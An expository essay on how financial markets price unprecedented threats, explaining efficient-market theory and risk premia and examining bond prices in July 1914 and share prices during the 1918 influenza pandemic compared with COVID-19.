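# How Markets Have Priced Shocks Without Precedent, from 1914 to COVID-19 and AI

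## What it means for a price to register a threat

Financial economists and economic historians study how quickly, and how far, the prices of shares, bonds and other assets move when investors face a danger unlike any they have experienced, such as a general war, a pandemic or a technology that could overturn the economy. The answer matters even to people who own no shares, because governments, central banks and academics use market prices to gauge what the private sector expects. If prices respond slowly to new kinds of danger, a calm market is only weak evidence that people with money at stake think the danger is remote.

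Economists call it a repricing when an asset's price changes because investors have changed their view of a threat. Judging whether a repricing was late or too small requires some idea of how large it should have been, which depends on what goes into a price.

### Expected payments and the discount rate

A share entitles its holder to a company's dividends. A bond entitles its holder to interest and, at the end, to repayment of the loan. What either is worth today depends on the payments investors expect and on the discount rate, the rate at which they convert future payments into a value today. Campbell (2014), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, gives the standard formula, which for a constant discount rate amounts to this:

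price = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here r is the discount rate and each D is the expected dividend of a future year, which is the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes. A share with an expected dividend of 5 a year for ever, at a discount rate of 5 per cent, is worth 100. If bad news cuts the expected dividend to 4, the price drops to 80. If the expected dividend stays at 5 but the news raises the discount rate to 6 per cent, the price drops to about 83. Someone who saw only a fall of roughly a fifth could not tell which had happened.

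The discount rate consists of the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, and the risk premium, which is the extra expected return that investors demand for holding a risky asset. A threat can lower a share price by reducing expected dividends or by raising the risk premium. It can also put upward pressure on the price, because frightened investors bid up safe assets, which lowers the real interest rate and makes future payments worth more today. A bond's promised payments do not change, so a threat affects its price through the chance that the borrower fails to pay or pays in money that has lost its value.

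### The efficient market hypothesis

The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices reflect available information, so nobody can reliably profit from information that is already public. In its best-known statement, *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), the Chicago economist Eugene Fama called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. The reasoning rests on competition. A trader who learns something that the price does not yet reflect has a motive to buy or sell, and the trading moves the price until the information yields no further profit. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* adds that this works well when there is relatively free entry and the costs of information are low.

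Fama sorted tests of the efficient-market hypothesis by the type of information they cover. Weak-form tests cover only past prices, and strong-form tests cover private knowledge such as a company director's. The semi-strong form, which lies between them, holds that prices adjust to all public information, so it is the relevant version for a threat that anybody can read about in a newspaper.

Under the hypothesis, an efficient market can still be badly surprised by something that was not in the information investors had. Fama (1991), in a sequel also called *Efficient Capital Markets*, described the strictest version of the hypothesis as "surely false", because gathering information and trading on it cost money. He thought it more sensible to say that prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost. This concession probably matters more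 for strange threats than for familiar ones. Working out how a rise in interest rates affects a bank's dividends is routine, but working out how an unheard-of disaster affects them may take months, and Fama's version allows for some delay of that kind.

### An index at 100 and a loss of 40 per cent

Suppose a share index stands at 100, and investors then learn of a threat that would cut its value by 40 per cent, to 60. If we leave the risk premium aside for now, the index should fall to 100 − 40p, where p is the probability investors give to the threat. It falls to 99.6 if p is 1 per cent, to 96 if p is 10 per cent, and to 80 if p is 50 per cent.

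An index can easily fall 0.4 per cent on an ordinary day for no visible reason. So investors could think carefully about a catastrophe, conclude that it had a one per cent chance, and price it correctly, and an outsider would not be able to tell from the index.

A small fall in prices can mean that investors think a disaster is unlikely, that they expect it to do little damage, or that they have not thought about it. An index that has slipped from 100 to 96 is consistent with a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 points, a 40 per cent chance of losing 10, or a certain loss of 4. It is also consistent with a market in which the evidence supports a 50 per cent chance of losing 40, so that the index ought to be at 80, but most investors have not considered the threat.

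*Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*, a study of one small biotechnology company, EntreMed, gives a well-documented instance of inattention, though with good news rather than bad. The study reports that a Sunday article in the New York Times about possible new cancer drugs sent EntreMed's share price from about $12 at Friday's close to about $52 at Monday's. It closed above $30 in each of the three following weeks. Yet the journal Nature and several newspapers, including the New York Times, had reported the same breakthrough more than five months before. Investors had not ignored the first report altogether. The Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs* puts the rise on the day of the Nature paper at 28 per cent. The science was the same both times, so the two moves can hardly both have been right, but whether the first was too small or the second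 too large is open to argument.

The example of the index also assumes that investors gave the threat no chance at all before the news. If they already put it at 10 per cent, the starting price of 100 reflects that, and a rise to 50 per cent takes the index down to about 83 instead of 80. The price moves by the size of the loss multiplied by the *change* in its probability. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, show how much estimates depend on measuring that change. On the afternoon of the US presidential election of 2004, leaked exit polls cut George W. Bush's chance of re-election by about 30 percentage points on a betting exchange, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost about 0.7 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that a certain Bush defeat would have lowered the index by 2.3 per cent. Repeating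 the calculation for every half hour of the night gave an average of 2.1 per cent. Snowberg and his co-authors then imagined a researcher without the betting odds, who has to guess Bush's chance beforehand and choose the period over which to measure the index. Twenty-seven reasonable combinations of guesses gave answers between −7.5 and +12.8 per cent, and only one matched the estimate from the betting odds.

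A single price also averages over very different outcomes. Options are contracts that pay out only if a price passes an agreed level, so their prices show more of the range. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, used options before the invasion and found that investors were pricing in a 70 per cent chance that war would lower share prices by up to 15 per cent, a 20 per cent chance of a fall between 15 and 30 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of a larger fall. The average loss is about 13 per cent, using the midpoints of the first two bands and 35 per cent for the last. From the index alone, an observer could at best have inferred that average, but not the one-in-ten chance of a loss more than twice as large.

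### The risk premium and the joint-hypothesis problem

Investors dislike risk, which the calculations so far have ignored. This matters most in a disaster, because it would make investors poorer just when the asset lost its value. If the chance of disaster is again 10 per cent, and investors value a dollar in the disaster twice as highly as a dollar without it, the disaster carries a weight of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, against 0.9 for no disaster. Its share of the total is 0.2/1.1, or about 18 per cent. With the interest rate unchanged, the index falls to 92.7 instead of 96. An outsider who ignored risk aversion would conclude that investors saw an 18 per cent chance of disaster, when they actually saw a 10 per cent chance.

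Campbell calls the blend of probability and need in a price a "util-prob", a word he borrows from the economist Paul Samuelson. *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) shows by counting unknowns that collecting more prices does not separate the two. In an economy with two possible conditions, good and bad, each of which can follow the other, there are four prices to observe, one for a dollar in each future condition as seen from each present one. Those four prices are not enough to work out the six unknowns they depend on, which are two probabilities (the other two follow, since the chances must add up to one) and four adjustments for risk.

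In 2015 the economist Stephen Ross proposed a way to recover investors' beliefs from prices by restricting the form that the risk adjustments can take. Borovička and his co-authors show that this restriction gives investors' true beliefs only in special circumstances. It generally fails when shocks to the economy are permanent, which rules it out for many of the threats where it would be most useful. They conclude that one needs evidence from outside the prices, such as a record of how often each condition has followed the other. No such record exists for a shock without precedent.

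Fama argued that to show a price failed to reflect the news, one must know what price would have reflected it, which requires a theory of how investors value risk. If the observed price and the theory disagree, either may be wrong. Because of this joint-hypothesis problem, Fama concluded in 1991 that "market efficiency per se is not testable". He made the same point in an interview with Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, saying that nobody can claim prices reflect all the information without taking a position on what the price should be. The problem applies to both critics and defenders of market efficiency. A critic who says the index should have been at 80 when it was at 96 has assumed a probability, a loss and a risk premium, and a defender can usually find other assumptions that yield 96.

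Fama thought event studies nearly avoid the problem. An event study measures price changes in a short window around a dated piece of news. When one company bids for another, he reported, the target's shares rise by more than 15 per cent on average over the three days around the announcement, while shares in general return about 0.04 per cent a day. The gap is so wide that it doesn't matter which theory of the proper return is used. Such studies typically find that prices adjust within a day, and Fama considered this the cleanest evidence for efficiency.

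This evidence is good, but it comes from takeovers and dividend announcements, which happen often enough for researchers to average away the noise. They can't do that with a new kind of shock, which happens only once. Critics also complain that prices respond slowly to such shocks, and Fama himself acknowledged that the joint-hypothesis problem returns when prices respond slowly.

### The hindsight problem

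Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether a price registered a threat, because the fact that a disaster happened does not show that it had been likely. Suppose the chance of the 40 per cent loss really was 1 per cent, and the index stood at 99.6. If the disaster then happened, the index would fall to 60, and 99.6 would seem to have been far too high, even though it was the right price.

A disaster's arrival does give some evidence of how likely it was. It is fifty times as likely to happen if its chance was 50 per cent as if its chance was 1 per cent, so a person undecided between those figures should lean heavily towards the higher one. But this reasoning works only for threats that somebody picked out before the outcome. Historians tend to pick threats because they came true, and cases chosen that way will all be disasters whatever the odds were. Econlib, an economics website, quotes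 Fama making a similar complaint in 2010 about talk of bubbles. He thought most of them were "twenty-twenty hindsight", because people who call prices too high become famous when they are right and are forgotten when they are wrong.

### Three tests that history allows

Three kinds of evidence can still help show whether investors judged a threat unlikely or overlooked it.

Drift, in which a price keeps moving in the same direction after news is out, suggests that the first change was too small. If prices fully reflected public news, the next move would be as likely to be above what investors expected as below it. In ordinary markets, Campbell notes, share prices tend to keep rising after good earnings announcements and falling after bad ones, although the effect has weakened in recent years, perhaps because traders have exploited it.

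The test is easy to misuse on a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cut an index from 100 to 60. As its probability rises from 1 per cent to 10, to 50 and then to certainty, a perfectly efficient index falls to 99.6, 96, 80 and finally 60. Each fall is a response to fresh bad news, though together they look like drift. The price of 96 was fair, because nine times in ten the threat would have passed and the index would have returned to 100. The test is therefore informative only if the price keeps falling without further news to explain it, or if the falls still appear on average in a sample that includes threats that came to nothing.

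Comparing markets avoids some of this. Two assets with identical payments should have the same price, and two assets exposed to the same danger should at least move at about the same time. Before the Iraq war, traders on a betting exchange could buy a contract that paid only if Saddam Hussein lost power. Leigh and colleagues found that the oil price moved closely with that contract, and the relationship implied that war would add about $10 to the price of a barrel. Traders in both markets were evidently responding to the same news. If the contract had moved and oil had not, a low probability of war could not have been the reason, because the probability was the same for everyone. Researchers would have had to ask whether war really threatened the oil supply, whether oil traders demanded a different premium, or whether they were not paying attention.

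The remaining test uses probabilities stated at the time in forecasts, letters to clients, minutes and betting odds, because a price alone does not reveal them. Another result from Snowberg and colleagues, on US presidential elections between 1928 and 1996, shows why they matter. If each election is treated as a coin toss, as in an earlier study, a Republican victory appears to have raised share prices by 1.3 per cent, which is not statistically significant. Using the odds that Wall Street bettors quoted for the older elections raises the estimate to 3.0 per cent, which is significant. However, the people who wrote such documents may not have been the investors whose trades set the price. Memoirs are less reliable still, because their writers already knew what had happened.

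### What "without precedent" can mean

People call an event unprecedented in at least three senses, and a market's failure to price it is stronger evidence against market efficiency in some senses than in others.

When an event has never happened before, investors have no past frequency to start from and must reason from theory or loose analogies. They are likely to disagree about what the available information implies. Fama (1970) listed such disagreement as a possible, though not a necessary, source of inefficiency. A small price move in this situation may be a mistake, but it is hard to show that it was unreasonable.

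In other cases the event has happened, but not within living memory. Written accounts exist, so the information is public by the standard of the efficient market hypothesis, but nobody now trading has been through anything like it. Theories disagree about whether this lack of experience matters. Some hold that investors gradually come to treat such dangers as impossible, which is called disaster myopia, whereas in rare-disaster models investors remember the dangers well and demand a premium for the risk.

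In the third, narrower sense, the event does not appear in the data that investors used. Fama observed in 1970 that if the pattern of returns stays the same over time, past returns are the best guide to the range of future ones. That is a strong condition, and even when it holds, a short record can mislead. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in thirty years of data, so anyone who estimates the risk from those years will probably find none. The disaster may still appear in a longer series or in another country's records. If it does, investors who missed it have much less excuse than those who face something new.

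## July 1914 and the bond market's late response to the First World War

Europe had not had a general war since Napoleon's defeat in 1815, so no investor in 1914 had lived through one, but many people had written about what such a war would do to markets. London's market had the most to lose. According to a London Review of Books review of *Saving the City*, Richard Roberts's history of the 1914 crisis, a third of the world's securities traded on the London Stock Exchange. Ferguson and Schularick (2006) estimate in *The Empire Effect* that more than £4 billion flowed from Britain to other countries between 1865 and 1914. The other great powers were large borrowers, and their bonds made up about half of the foreign government debt quoted in London.

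As early as 1885, The Economist's editors expected that war would lead governments to borrow heavily and push up interest rates, that continental banks would pull gold out of London, and that the bonds of European governments would drop. They thought war could mean "little else than bankruptcy" for Russia. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, a 2005 draft by the historian Niall Ferguson, quotes the article and notes that only a minority of later commentators doubted that a war between the powers would cause steep falls in bond prices. In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch put the immediate loss at 25 to 50 per cent. The journalist Norman Angell argued in his best-seller *The Great Illusion* that investors would punish an aggressor by dumping its bonds. So investors had at least a rough figure for the loss. If they were calm in July 1914, they either considered war unlikely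 or gave it little thought.

### From Sarajevo to the closing of the exchanges

The financial press quoted government bonds by their yield, which is the yearly interest as a percentage of the price. A British consol, a bond with no repayment date, paid £2.50 a year, so at a price of £75 it yielded 3.33 per cent. If investors sold and the price dropped, the yield rose. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008) collects weekly yields from The Economist for the bonds of five powers. The last column of the table converts these yields into a change in price, treating every bond as if it had no repayment date, so its figures are approximate.

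| Government bond | 26 June | 10 July | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July | Change in price, 26 June to 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British 2.5% consols | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 | −6.2% |
| French 3% rentes | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 | −1.4% |
| German 3% | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 | −5.1% |
| Russian 5% | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 | −2.6% |
| Austrian 4% | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 | −8.2% |

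On 28 June a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Over the next two weeks yields on British and Austrian bonds edged down, meaning their prices rose. The interest rate on first-class commercial bills, the short-term loans that financed trade, also fell in the first week, from 2⅜ to 1⅞ per cent. On 5 July Kaiser Wilhelm privately promised Austria his full support in any war with Serbia, even one that brought in Russia, so investors could not have read about it.

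Austria's bonds fell first. Their yield rose from 4.65 to 4.94 per cent in the week to 17 July, which means their price fell by about 6 per cent. Some of this may have been ordinary variation, because the yield had already stood at 4.82 per cent in mid-June, before the assassination. British and Russian bonds did not fall that week, which would make sense if traders feared a clash between Austria and Serbia but expected the other powers to stay out. The Russian figure is weak evidence, though, because the yield stayed at exactly 4.13 per cent for eight weeks. The bond was an old loan from 1822 and may have rarely traded.

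The next sign came from Berlin, where Dresdner Bank, one of Germany's largest, began selling shares on 18 July. Sir Edward Holden, the chairman of Midland Bank in London, later called this "the first semi-official intimation of a European conflagration". Standpoint's *Insider War Trading* (2014), a short notice of Roberts's book, asks whether Dresdner's managers had worked out what was coming or had been tipped off. Nobody seems to know. If they had been tipped off, the episode is weak evidence against the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, which covers only public information.

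The first English-language report Ferguson found that the Balkan crisis might hurt financial markets appeared on page 19 of The Times on 22 July, more than three weeks after the assassination. It said that worsening relations between Austria and Serbia had "entirely overshadowed" the opening of the stock markets, and that members of the Stock Exchange had until then been preoccupied with Ulster, where Protestants were resisting Irish Home Rule. The same day, a Russian diplomat in Berlin warned a German colleague that German investors would pay for Austria's policy with their own securities.

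Austria delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on the evening of 23 July. Roberts, in *The unknown financial crisis of 1914*, treats this as the moment when investors changed their minds about the risk of a major European war. The yields in the bond table fit his account only with a delay of a few days. On 24 July the consol yield was just 0.04 points above the previous week's and no higher than before Sarajevo. Yields on British, German, Russian and Austrian bonds all jumped over the following week, as Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July and Russia began general mobilisation on the 31st. Shares fell more than bonds, with Canadian Pacific Railway losing 15 per cent and the copper company Rio Tinto 24 per cent between 20 and 30 July.

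These last prices are hard to read as forecasts, because many of the sellers had to sell. Jobbers, the dealers who made the market on the London Stock Exchange, had borrowed from banks to buy shares and pledged the shares as security. When prices fell, the banks demanded more security, and jobbers who couldn't provide it went bankrupt. Foreign debtors meanwhile struggled to send money to London. From 27 July the merchant banks, which guaranteed the bills used to pay for about half of world trade, stopped accepting new ones, so even solvent foreign firms lost their usual way of paying. Europeans sold American securities and brought the money home, and the pound rose from $4.88 on 23 July to $6.25 on 4 August. Consols lost more than twice as much as Russian bonds over the five weeks, although Britain was not yet at war and might have stayed out, probably because people were selling whatever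 they could turn into cash.

The Vienna and Budapest stock exchanges decided to shut on Sunday 26 July, and by 30 July every exchange in continental Europe had closed. London closed on the morning of Friday 31 July, before trading began, and New York closed the same day. Roberts reports that for six weeks in August and early September, the only stock exchanges open anywhere were those of New Zealand, Tokyo and the Colorado mining exchange in Denver. London did not reopen until 4 January 1915.

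Official prices never showed the full repricing, because trading stopped when the London stock market was down only 7 per cent on the year. Ferguson thinks open markets would probably have collapsed as badly as in 1929, or worse. He pieced together some later prices from scattered reports in The Times of street trades. By the end of 1914 Russian government bonds had lost 8.8 per cent, consols 9.3, French rentes 13.2 and Austrian bonds 23. Only the Austrian loss came close to the bottom of Bloch's range. The losses would probably have been larger in a free market, because trading was thin and the British government was supporting the market with a moratorium on debts, new paper money and a guarantee for the Bank of England's purchases of bills.

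Holders of these bonds later lost far more. By 1920 British government bonds had lost 46 per cent, including interest and adjusted for inflation, and British shares had lost 27 per cent. Russia's new Bolshevik government defaulted in February 1918, when one of the main pre-war Russian loans was already trading below 45 per cent of its face value. Most of these losses can't count as a slow response to July 1914, because investors who correctly foresaw war might still have expected a short one, as many in the City did. They learned of the war's length, the inflation and the revolution only from years of further news.

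### Ferguson's explanation for the calm

The slow response of July 1914 followed thirty years in which political news had affected the London bond market less and less. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, measured the change by comparing bond prices with editorial commentary in the financial press, which shows how investors viewed political events at the time. He found that such events affected London prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. Before 1880, political news had caused violent swings in the prices of Austrian, French, German and Russian bonds. In the ten years before 1914, the great powers' crises over Morocco and the Balkans caused, in his words, "scarcely a tremor".

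Ferguson tested several possible reasons:

- Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. Nearly all of Europe's central banks had committed themselves to it by 1908, and bondholders may have worried less that a crisis would end in payment in depreciated money.
- Closer links between financial markets might have brought in more buyers from more countries, so that one group's alarm moved prices less.
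- The great powers had changed their fiscal policies, and a government with sounder finances is less likely to default when it has to pay for an army.
- National bond markets had become more separate from one another. If French savers hold most of France's debt, for example, a scare in London produces fewer sellers.

He preferred the last of these explanations, but concluded that even it "cannot explain why the London market was so slow" in 1914. That seems right. A lasting change in who owns the bonds might explain why prices respond weakly to everything, but not why the market barely moved until 24 July and then broke down within a week, since the owners were much the same throughout.

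Historians have described the war as the end of a long chain of crises, which makes it look highly probable. In 2008 Ferguson argued that if war really had been probable, more investors in the City would have seen it coming, because they were well informed and had friends in government. He therefore doubts the historians' account more than the investors' judgement. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier conclusion that the market was slow, since calm was reasonable if war was improbable. A slow market's calm would also be poor evidence that war was improbable. Choosing between the two explanations requires an estimate of the risk that does not itself come from investors' behaviour.

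Ferguson argued that investors could not have put a number on the risk. People before 1914 knew that a great war was possible, and popular novelists had already imagined a German conquest of England. Ferguson drew on John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that the prospect of a European war was uncertain in a stronger sense than a roulette spin, because there was no scientific basis for calculating its probability. Keynes thought that in such cases people treat the present as a good guide to the future and follow the majority opinion. This plausibly describes the City in early July. But investors who cannot calculate a probability still have to decide what to pay for an Austrian bond, and that price can be more or less sensible.

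### Whether investors made a mistake

Diplomats had defused the crises of the previous three summers, as Roberts points out, and Lord Rothschild expected this one to pass too. The historian T. G. Otte, in *July Crisis*, describes relations between the great powers in the spring of 1914 as relatively free of friction, especially compared with the years before. The crisis differed from earlier ones largely in ways investors could not see. The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *July Crisis 1914* notes that the pre-war alliances had generally restrained governments from fighting, but that this time Vienna and Berlin did not want another conference or mediation.

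Three peaceful summers were weaker evidence of continued peace than they may have seemed. If each crisis had carried a one-in-five chance of general war, all three would still have passed without one about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The record did not prove that diplomats would always find a settlement, but an investor who put the chance of war at 5 or 10 per cent in early July was probably not mistaken.

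Bond prices cannot show which of these investors was typical. If holders of consols expected to lose 9.3 per cent in a war, as street prices later showed they did, a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of war should have lowered the price by 0.9 per cent, which is less than consols gained in one quiet week in June. If they expected to lose 25 per cent, Bloch's most optimistic figure, the price should have fallen by 2.5 per cent, enough to be visible by 24 July. No such fall appeared, although frightened investors buying consols for safety may have hidden it. The last week is just as hard to interpret, because the 6.2 per cent fall in consols between 24 and 31 July implies that the chance of war rose by about 25 percentage points if investors expected Bloch's loss and by 67 if they expected the smaller one, before allowing for forced sales.

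The economists whose remarks the Brookings Institution published with Ferguson's 2008 paper did not much dispute that the war had surprised investors. Barry Eichengreen accepted this, and offered disaster myopia as one possible reason markets were calm after 2001. Hélène Rey objected to the broader claim that investors judge the risk of war by how recently they have seen one, because Ferguson had only four episodes and the evidence differed in each. She also suspected that markets sometimes price in wars that never happen, and wanted those errors counted along with the missed wars. Edward Glaeser asked for detailed prices from 25 June to 1 August 1914, to see how quickly investors had responded to each event. Weekly yields can't show that, which matters most for the days just before and after the ultimatum.

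William Nordhaus pointed to selection bias, since Ferguson had looked only at conflicts that turned out to be major. He suggested studying wars of all sizes, as well as border incidents and rumours of war. Verdickt (2020), in *The Effect of War Risk on Managerial and Investor Behavior*, did something similar for the Brussels stock exchange before 1914, using newspaper coverage to measure the danger of war. Share prices fell when war news increased. They tended to recover if war was only threatened, but kept falling once a war had begun. Company managers cut dividends, apparently to build reserves. An earlier draft, *Is bad news ever good for stocks?*, attributed the share price moves mainly to changes in the risk premium.

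This is good evidence against the idea that investors had stopped thinking about war. They marked shares down for threats that did not lead to war, a pattern Ferguson could not have found in a sample of great wars. Shares kept falling after war began, which looks more like underreaction. However, Belgium was a small country between two hostile powers, and its shareholders may have watched the news more anxiously than London investors who held Russian bonds.

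Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025), in *Canary in a Coal Mine*, challenge Ferguson more directly, because they also use bond prices. They conclude that regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans had led investors to begin anticipating major wars before 1914, though they too stress how hard such wars were to foresee. The two readings are partly compatible, since investors could have marked down some bonds during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 and still have taken the Sarajevo crisis for another local quarrel. The early fall in Austrian bonds fits this account but is unusual compared with other crises. Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026), in *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, used more than 300,000 monthly bond prices since 1822 and found that military threats lower the prices of the threatened state's bonds but don't affect those of the threatening state. Austria was the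 threatening state in July 1914, and its bonds may have fallen because bondholders were already thinking about Russia.

*Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) gives some support to Ferguson's side of the argument. Chadefaux used government bond yields to estimate how likely contemporaries had thought the wars that broke out between 1816 and 2007. He found that investors tended to underestimate the risk beforehand and to react with surprise once fighting began, and that they had not improved in 200 years. On this evidence, 1914 was typical. But the hindsight problem applies here too, because the sample includes only wars that broke out and omits the crises in which calm investors were right. Another reason for surprise, Chadefaux suggests, is that wars may be less likely to happen when people predict them, perhaps because governments act on the warning. The wars that did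 happen would then be disproportionately ones that investors had not expected.

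## Stock prices in the 1918 influenza pandemic, compared with 2020

The last year of the war brought another shock, an influenza pandemic that killed far more people than the fighting did. The New York Stock Exchange had closed in July 1914, but it traded throughout the pandemic, so prices exist for the whole period. American shares rose as the epidemic grew towards its peak, whereas in 2020 a much less deadly virus caused a crash. Investors in 1918 may have overlooked the danger or judged correctly that it would cost companies little. Or the pandemic may have lowered share prices while good news about the war raised them by more.

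### Share prices and deaths, 1918 to 1920

Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, estimate that influenza killed about 40 million people between 1918 and 1920, or 2.1 per cent of the world's population. India lost 16.7 million people, and the United States lost about 550,000, or 0.52 per cent of its population. Ordinary influenza kills mainly the very young and the old, but this strain also killed many adults of working age. Velde (2020), in *What Happened to the US Economy During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?*, puts the extra deaths among Americans aged 20 to 60 in 1918 at 300,000, equal to 0.77 per cent of the labour force.

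A fairly mild first wave spread in the spring of 1918. American newspapers first mentioned the arrival of the second, much deadlier wave on 14 August, and deaths nationwide peaked at 20,000 a week around 18 October. Velde found that the Dow Jones index of industrial shares rose 9 per cent between those two dates. It fell back to about its 14 August level in the second half of November, after the armistice of 11 November, and stayed there until late February 1919, while a third wave struck some cities. It then rose about 50 per cent over nine months. The recession of 1920–21 cut it in half, but economic historians don't usually connect that recession with influenza.

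The war makes these movements hard to interpret. The Allies were winning in the autumn of 1918, so hopes of victory may have lifted share prices while influenza lowered them. Peace also had a downside for shareholders, because American industry depended on war contracts, and after the armistice many firms waited to learn which ones the government would cancel. Fiscal and monetary policy were also unusually loose. The government was running a deficit of 20 per cent of GDP, and the Federal Reserve lent to banks at below-market rates so that they and their customers would buy war bonds. Judging by its annual report, the Federal Reserve's main concern about the epidemic was that it stopped cities from holding rallies to sell those bonds.

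Inflation is a further complication, since it can raise share prices without making shareholders richer. Price controls also distorted measured inflation. Wholesale prices fell 8 per cent in February 1919, when the controls ended.

### Estimates of the effect

Nobody compiled national accounts in 1918, so Velde reconstructed the course of the US economy from weekly and monthly figures such as factory employment, coal output and bank payments. Industrial output fell by 20 per cent between July 1918 and January 1919, then recovered almost at once. Business failures kept declining. In New York State, factory employment fell by 4 per cent in October, at the height of the epidemic, and recovered in November. It fell by 8 per cent between December and June, after the worst of the epidemic had passed. Largely because of this timing, Velde attributes most of the recession to the armistice.

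Barro and his co-authors tried to separate the effects of influenza from those of the war by comparing countries. Using annual data from 1901 to 1929, they related each country's economic growth to its death rates from influenza and combat. Many countries that suffered badly from influenza had stayed out of the war, which helps to distinguish the two effects. At the worldwide death rate of 2.1 per cent, influenza lowered GDP per person by about 6 per cent and consumption by about 8 per cent. At the American death rate, the losses were 1.5 and 2.1 per cent.

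Applying the same method to share returns in 27 countries gives an estimate that influenza lowered inflation-adjusted returns by 28 percentage points at the worldwide death rate and by 7 points at the American one. The estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the American figure runs from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 2. War deaths had a statistically significant effect, lowering returns by 19 points at the average combat death rate.

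Inflation may account for much of the estimated loss for shareholders. Barro and colleagues also find that influenza raised inflation by about 5 percentage points at the American death rate. If a shareholder's real return fell by 7 points and inflation accounted for 5 of them, share prices in dollars would have fallen by only about 2 per cent. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of countries, but it suggests one reason why an index in dollars might show so little of the loss.

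Burdekin (2021), in *Death and the stock market*, studied the United States and nine European countries and found a clearer effect, with share prices falling significantly when death rates surged. He used monthly figures, which suit an epidemic that peaked within weeks better than annual ones. All but two of the ten countries were neutral throughout the war, so war news is a less likely explanation than it would be for the United States alone. He measured deaths from all causes because investors at the time had no separate monthly count for influenza. Deaths in earlier months did not help explain returns, which is evidence against drift.

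Del Angel, Fohlin and Weidenmier (2021), in *Do Global Pandemics Matter for Stock Prices?*, make the strongest claim that the pandemic affected American share prices. They built an equally weighted weekly index of 149 New York shares from September 1918 to March 1920. The index ranged from 54 to about 78 and had a correlation of −0.73 with the death rate from influenza and pneumonia in 35 cities. They also used equations that predict each week's share prices, deaths and war news from the previous two weeks. They estimated that deaths accounted for 24 per cent of the unpredictable movement in share prices over 16 weeks, and war news for less than 4 per cent. Deaths lowered prices in all nine industries they examined.

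These results probably overstate influenza's effect on share prices. Deaths were highest near the start of the period and mostly much lower later, while share prices rose strongly in 1919, and two series that trend in opposite directions will be correlated whatever the cause. Counting New York Times articles that mention the war alongside words such as "casualties" is a crude measure of war news because it does not distinguish victories from defeats. The method also assumes that an unexpected rise in deaths cannot affect share prices until the following week. Taken literally, the results would mean that investors responded late to deaths they could already have read about, which is hard to reconcile with Burdekin's monthly evidence.

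### Large daily moves since 1900

In *The Unprecedented Stock Market Reaction to COVID-19*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared pandemics using journalists' explanations for large market moves. They listed every day on which US share prices rose or fell by more than 2.5 per cent, read the lead article about each move in the next day's newspapers, and assigned the journalist's explanation to one of 16 categories. They found 1,143 such days between 2 January 1900 and 30 April 2020. These were only 3.5 per cent of trading days but accounted for 47 per cent of the market's total variation, measured by squared daily returns.

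Before 24 February 2020, journalists had attributed none of more than 1,100 large stock market moves to an infectious disease or to a government's response to one. Newspapers cited COVID-19 or the policies against it as the cause of 23 or 24 of the 27 large moves between that date and the end of April. The count is uncertain because the Wall Street Journal blamed pandemic policy for the fall on 20 March, while the New York Times gave no clear reason.

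Baker and his co-authors reread every article about a large move between 1918 and 1920, because their original categories did not record policy responses to disease separately. They still found no mention of influenza as a cause. The market was unusually steady for much of the pandemic. It made only seven large moves between January 1918 and the signing of the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919, about half the average rate since 1900, and the Wall Street Journal linked four of them to the war. Journalists also didn't blame influenza for any of the ten large moves of 1957–58 and 1968, although the pandemics of those years killed about 116,000 and 100,000 Americans.

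This evidence shows convincingly that influenza did not cause sudden, recognised shocks to share prices, but it is less informative about gradual ones. A market that lost 0.2 per cent a day for fifty trading days would be down almost 10 per cent without a single large move. Baker and colleagues reply that the Dow rose over most of 1918 and 1919, so there was no slow decline either. That rules out a large fall in the index, but the Dow may still have risen less than it would have without influenza.

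The table compares the two pandemics. Its figures for 2020 end in the spring, except the death count, which runs to June. COVID-19 killed many more people after that.

| United States | 1918–20 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths, share of population | 0.52% | 0.037% by 23 June |
| Share prices | Dow up 9%, 14 August to 18 October 1918 | S&P 500 down 33%, 21 February to 23 March |
| Large daily moves that newspapers attributed to disease | 0 | 23 or 24 by 30 April |
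| Employment in farming and manufacturing | 61% | 10% |
| Business closures | Mostly places of entertainment, for a median of 28 days | Non-essential businesses, in counties with about 70% of the population by late March |

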